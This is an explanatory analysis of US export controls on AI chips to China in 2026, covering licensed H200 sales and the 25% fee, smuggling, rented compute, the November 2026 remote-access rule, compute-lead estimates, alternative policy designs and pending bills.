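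Sacks was largely right that China was rejecting the H200, at least until July, and the critics were right that Beijing would go on protecting domestic chipmakers. Licensed sales did not bring the large increase in Chinese compute that the critics feared, because 80,000 H200s would add only about 7% to what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But their warning was about large numbers of chips, which China never received. The claim that sales would take significant revenue from Huawei also went largely untested, because Nvidia sold so few H200s and Huawei had little trouble finding buyers.

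### Why the year is a weak test of the fee

The 25% fee probably had little effect on the number of H200s that entered China, because when a tight limit already restricts imports, a fee is paid out of the scarcity rent. In the invented market, with both governments' limits in force, that rent is $100,000 per imported chip, so even a $90,000 fee would leave imports at 20,000.

The treasury would have collected at most about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales. It could have collected more on the stock in Hong Kong, because customs charges the fee whether or not China later admits the chips. If customs had charged it on all 600,000 chips at a customs value of $30,000 each, the total would have been $4.5 billion. The fee is non-refundable, so someone would have paid it on chips that Chinese buyers could not use, and that risk might discourage sellers more than the fee itself.

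The licence applications give a little evidence about demand. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China, mostly after Trump announced the 25% charge, so the fee evidently did not put off most potential buyers. But applications do not commit anyone to buy, and companies that expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need. The figure also does not show how many more chips they would have wanted without the fee.

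Even if China had opened its market, 2026 would not have been a much better test of the fee. Applications were almost four times the estimated American cap, so the cap would probably have limited sales before the fee did. To measure the fee's effect on Chinese purchases or Huawei's income, researchers would need a period in which neither government's limit on quantity was restricting sales.

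## Leaks, rented compute and other designs for compute policy

Nvidia's licensed H200 sales supplied a small part of the American compute that Chinese developers used in 2026. Far more came from smuggled chips and from compute rented in data centres abroad. Both sources weaken any restriction on chip sales, especially strict ones.

### How leaks change the comparison

Smugglers earn the difference between the price in the restricted country and the price elsewhere, less their own costs. In the same invented market, domestic output is stuck at 20,000 chips and an imported chip costs $60,000. A ban raises the price to $180,000, and a quota of 65,000 raises it to $115,000. If smugglers can deliver any number of chips at an extra cost of $40,000 each, the price can't stay above $100,000, and buyers want 100,000 chips at that price. Smugglers supply 15,000 of them under the quota and 80,000 under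 the ban, so the country ends up with the same compute either way. A 25% fee creates a price gap of only $15,000, so smuggling would lose money.

Smuggling also cuts domestic producers' revenue under the ban from $3.6 billion to $2.0 billion, because smuggled chips hold the price down. In reality, smugglers' costs probably rise with volume, so a ban would still withhold more chips than a quota, though the difference would be smaller than the earlier calculation implied.

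Rented compute has a different effect, because a developer who rents abroad legally pays no smuggler's premium. Suppose half the buyers in the invented market can do their work on chips rented abroad, at a price equivalent to $60,000 each, and use 70,000 of them. The other half, who need chips at home, bid for the 20,000 that domestic producers make and pay $160,000 each. Under a complete ban on chip sales, the country then uses 90,000 chips, more than under a fully enforced quota of 65,000, and its chipmakers still earn $3.2 billion. Banning sales while leaving rental open therefore gives the restricting government little of what it wants on either measure.

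### Estimates of smuggling and rental

Epoch AI built a database of alleged chip diversions in 2024 and 2025. They added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Some allegations may be false and some smuggling never comes to light, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that public data show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, that would be about 220,000 chips, nearly three times Nvidia's licensed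 sales in the quarter to October. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and the main evidence that these were AI servers is their high average price.

Nanos and colleagues also say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H200, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 1.2 million chips, four times Epoch's total for the end of 2025. The extra year explains part of the difference. Some of the rest comes from their method. They compare the chips leaving factories with the data centres they can find outside China, so they would count chips in any data centre they missed as smuggled.

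Even one company's chips can be hard to trace. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented compute to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

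Rental is probably a larger leak than smuggling, but the evidence for its size is weaker because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to the compute China owns. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

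These figures are roughly consistent. Epoch's numbers imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal sources and 300,000 from smuggling. Adding 60% for rental gives 2.4 million, half of it smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million from all sources. However, the estimates cover different dates and share some data, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. Epoch, for example, drew on an earlier estimate that Grunewald helped produce.

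### What the November 2026 rule requires

Renting compute to Chinese companies was generally legal until an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports.

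Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 214 B300s. That is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest models need, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

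Morrison Foerster points out several features that widen the rule. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers operators that buy chips for another purpose and later take on Chinese customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt.

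A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In Singapore, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore import chips without the licence that local data-centre operators need (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). American companies that serve Chinese customers above the threshold still need a licence under the first part of the rule.

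The rule disrupted trade quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to the Entity List. It is too early to say how much Chinese rental the rule will end, because BIS could license much of it and is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

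Data centres inside the United States are the main gap. BIS regulates exports, and selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Chinese company can therefore still use chips in American data centres from abroad, and closing that gap probably requires a new law.

### How large is the American lead?

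The most widely quoted estimates come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before President Trump approved H200 sales. With no exports and no smuggling, it estimated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, the lead would shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. (The body of the report gives 1.3 as the lowest figure.)

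Much of each range comes from uncertainty about how widely American companies will learn to use 4-bit calculation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the H200 needs at least 8 bits. Using fewer bits is faster but less accurate, and in late 2025 developers were not yet using 4-bit numbers for most training. If American companies learn to use them widely, their Blackwells will provide more computing power and the lead will be at the upper end of the range.

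The estimates also assume that China's own output is only 1–2% of America's, which requires the United States and its allies to maintain and strengthen their limits on chip-making tools. In the export scenarios, the Chinese government subsidises H200 purchases by up to $15 billion and some smuggling continues. Where factory capacity is short, chips made for China partly replace chips for American buyers.

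Actual shipments in 2026 were far below the unlimited scenario. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the institute expected China to buy more than two million chips in a year without restrictions. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, while Nvidia's revenue suggests sales of about 80,000. Based on Epoch's production figures and the higher sales number, Nvidia's output for the rest of the world would be about 19 times China's new supply from its own factories and licensed imports. Counting other American chips would raise that ratio, and counting smuggled and rented chips would lower it.

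A ratio of 1.2 now looks far-fetched. On the same production figures, China would need to buy nearly ten million H200s to bring the ratio that low, almost three times the number of chips that companies applied to ship. Buying two million would lower it from 19 to about seven, which is still a large change.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives much smaller leads because it measures something else. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Its authors tested two policies:

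| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict limits on chips more than triple the lead in 2030 if China's chipmakers remain short of tools and memory, but raise it by only two-thirds if they don't. The effect of chip limits therefore depends largely on the limits on tools.

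### Five designs compared

A government that wants a different policy from today's mixture has at least five options.

| Design | China's compute | Chinese chipmakers' income | American revenue | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chips, with tool limits | Lowest, if leaks are small | High prices on limited output | No chip sales, fewer tool sales | Washington can lift it at once, but Chinese investment remains |
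| Fixed fee | Highest of the sales options | Slightly above free trade | Large sales, plus the fee | The rate is easy to change, but sold chips stay in China |
| Auctioned licences | Depends on the number of licences | Between a fee and a ban | Limited sales, plus the winning bids | Auctions can stop, but sold chips stay in China |
| Cap tied to China's output | Near a chosen ratio, if estimates of output are good | Depends on the formula | Varies with Chinese output | The cap adjusts, but sold chips stay in China |
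| Revocable rental | High while it lasts | Lower, where rented chips can replace domestic ones | Regular income for cloud companies | Access can end in days, but trained models remain |

As long as Chinese chipmakers can't expand much, a ban adds the least to their revenue for each chip withheld, and Nvidia has other customers waiting. But a ban creates the widest price gap, so it needs much better enforcement than a fee.

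A fixed fee, by contrast, can raise a lot of money but let a rival buy a lot of compute. If Chinese companies bought two million H200s a year at $30,000 each, a 25% fee would raise $15 billion annually. Those chips would also provide more compute than China's factories made in 2026. The fee suits a government that wants money and market share and believes that each extra chip does only modest harm.

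Auctioning export licences would show what compute is worth to Chinese buyers, which nobody outside China knows well. An auction denominated in total processing performance would also stop buyers from using each licence for the best chip they could get. But Nvidia could raise its chip prices and leave little revenue for the treasury, as in Krishna's model of a foreign monopolist. Beijing could also tell Chinese companies not to bid against each other. And selling licences would face the same legal objections as the H200 fee.

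AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes keeping America's relative advantage fixed, instead of maximizing it, by tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own. A limit at exact parity would have excluded the H200 in 2026, since Huawei doesn't plan to match it until late 2027 at the earliest. Chips no better than Huawei's add less to China's frontier capability and compete more directly with Huawei, so Beijing is likely to refuse them. Chinese regulators banned imports of the weaker H20 in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress.

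A government could tie quantity to Chinese output in a similar way. Suppose it wanted a lead of ten to one and American companies made 23 million H100-equivalents. China could then have 2.3 million. If its own factories made 1.1 million, the United States would allow exports of 1.2 million. Each extra chip from Huawei would reduce imports by one, leaving China's total unchanged. The formula would discourage substitutes poorly, because Huawei would have a guaranteed market for every chip it added. It also depends on production figures that nobody has. Estimates of China's 2025 output differed by 600,000 chips, and an error of that size would make the cap wrong by the same amount. China would also have reason to hide some of its production, since that would raise the cap.

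Rental is the easiest form of access to withdraw. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that American governments may have deliberately left it open to Chinese companies, because it lets officials see what those companies are doing, keeps customers for American firms and preserves leverage. Rental is also lucrative: at the median cloud price the Institute for Progress used, renting one H200 for a year costs about $25,000, close to the price of buying it, although the provider also has to pay for electricity and buildings out of the rent.

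Rented compute gives Washington leverage only if it can see the rentals and is willing to end them. It can neither see nor control rentals through obscure foreign operators. Under the November rule, BIS could build a better system by licensing American cloud companies to serve Chinese customers up to a limit. But a model trained on rented chips keeps its abilities after the rental ends, so revoking access limits only future computing. Beijing would probably also keep funding Huawei, because Chinese developers know that Washington could cut them off.

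### The cost of changing the rules

Any of these designs would work less well if buyers expected it to change. Suppose a buyer in the invented market pays $75,000 for a chip under a fee and thinks there is a 50% chance of a ban next year, which would raise the price to $180,000. The expected price next year is then $127,500, so the buyer would expect to save money by stockpiling chips now unless each would lose more than $52,500 of its value in storage. If everyone expected the fee to last, the buyer would not have this reason to stockpile.

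American policy has both tightened and loosened. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend export controls to rented compute. The next day BIS eased its policy on H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that decision as a sign of "willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access". Ten months later, BIS restricted the rental of compute.

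Alternating between loose and strict export controls gives China some of the benefits of each. Its companies stockpile foreign chips and tools when controls are loose, and its chipmakers gain customers when controls are strict. In principle, the chance that imports will return should discourage investment in Chinese chip factories. But Beijing's limits on H200 imports have largely removed that risk, so American reversals now encourage stockpiling more than they discourage Chinese chipmakers.

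BIS published the November rule on 16 November and applied it three days later, which left buyers almost no time to stock up. The earlier tool and memory controls had left them months, which was a mistake.

### Compensating American companies

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that governments reverse strict controls because the controls now hurt companies that can lobby effectively against them. In 1960 the US government paid for 65% of American research and development, so technology companies had good reason not to fight its export controls. By 2024 its share was 19%, and in 2022 China accounted for more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

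One proposal is to combine stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. The credits would give companies less reason to oppose the controls and would make up for the smaller market, which would otherwise reduce the reward for research.

One objection is that chipmakers already sell all they can make, so losing China affects their profits but not their research. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that output may not fall in the short run, but argue that companies plan research around the size of their future market. Another objection is that the government would be paying some of the world's richest companies to obey the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this has "some force", but answer that controls defeat their own purpose if they weaken American research. They add that well-designed credits can reward extra research without simply raising profits.

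The record since 2022 gives the first objection some support. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that in the two years after the October 2022 controls, research spending rose 68% at the chip companies they affected and 27% at others. The affected companies were also the ones selling to the booming AI market, so they might have spent even more with access to China. A boom can hide the harm from controls, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen in a slump, when credits would matter more.

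The proposal's two aims, maintaining Nvidia's research and reducing its lobbying, also call for very different sums. Selling two million H200s a year at Nvidia's usual margin would bring in about $45 billion of gross profit. A credit large enough to make Nvidia indifferent to losing that profit would be enormous, while one just large enough to maintain its research might leave it lobbying as hard as before. The larger credit would shrink considerably if Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to make chips for other buyers, or if Beijing kept refusing the H200s, but Nvidia would then also have less reason to lobby.

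### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over compute that customers rent remotely. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud services too narrowly. The November rule makes the bill less urgent for data centres abroad, though a law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

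In August 2026 the American Action Forum listed three other proposals: the MATCH Act on chip-making tools, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill on notifying Congress of chip sales. The Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act were still pending on 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their supporters would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which the Democrats won in November.
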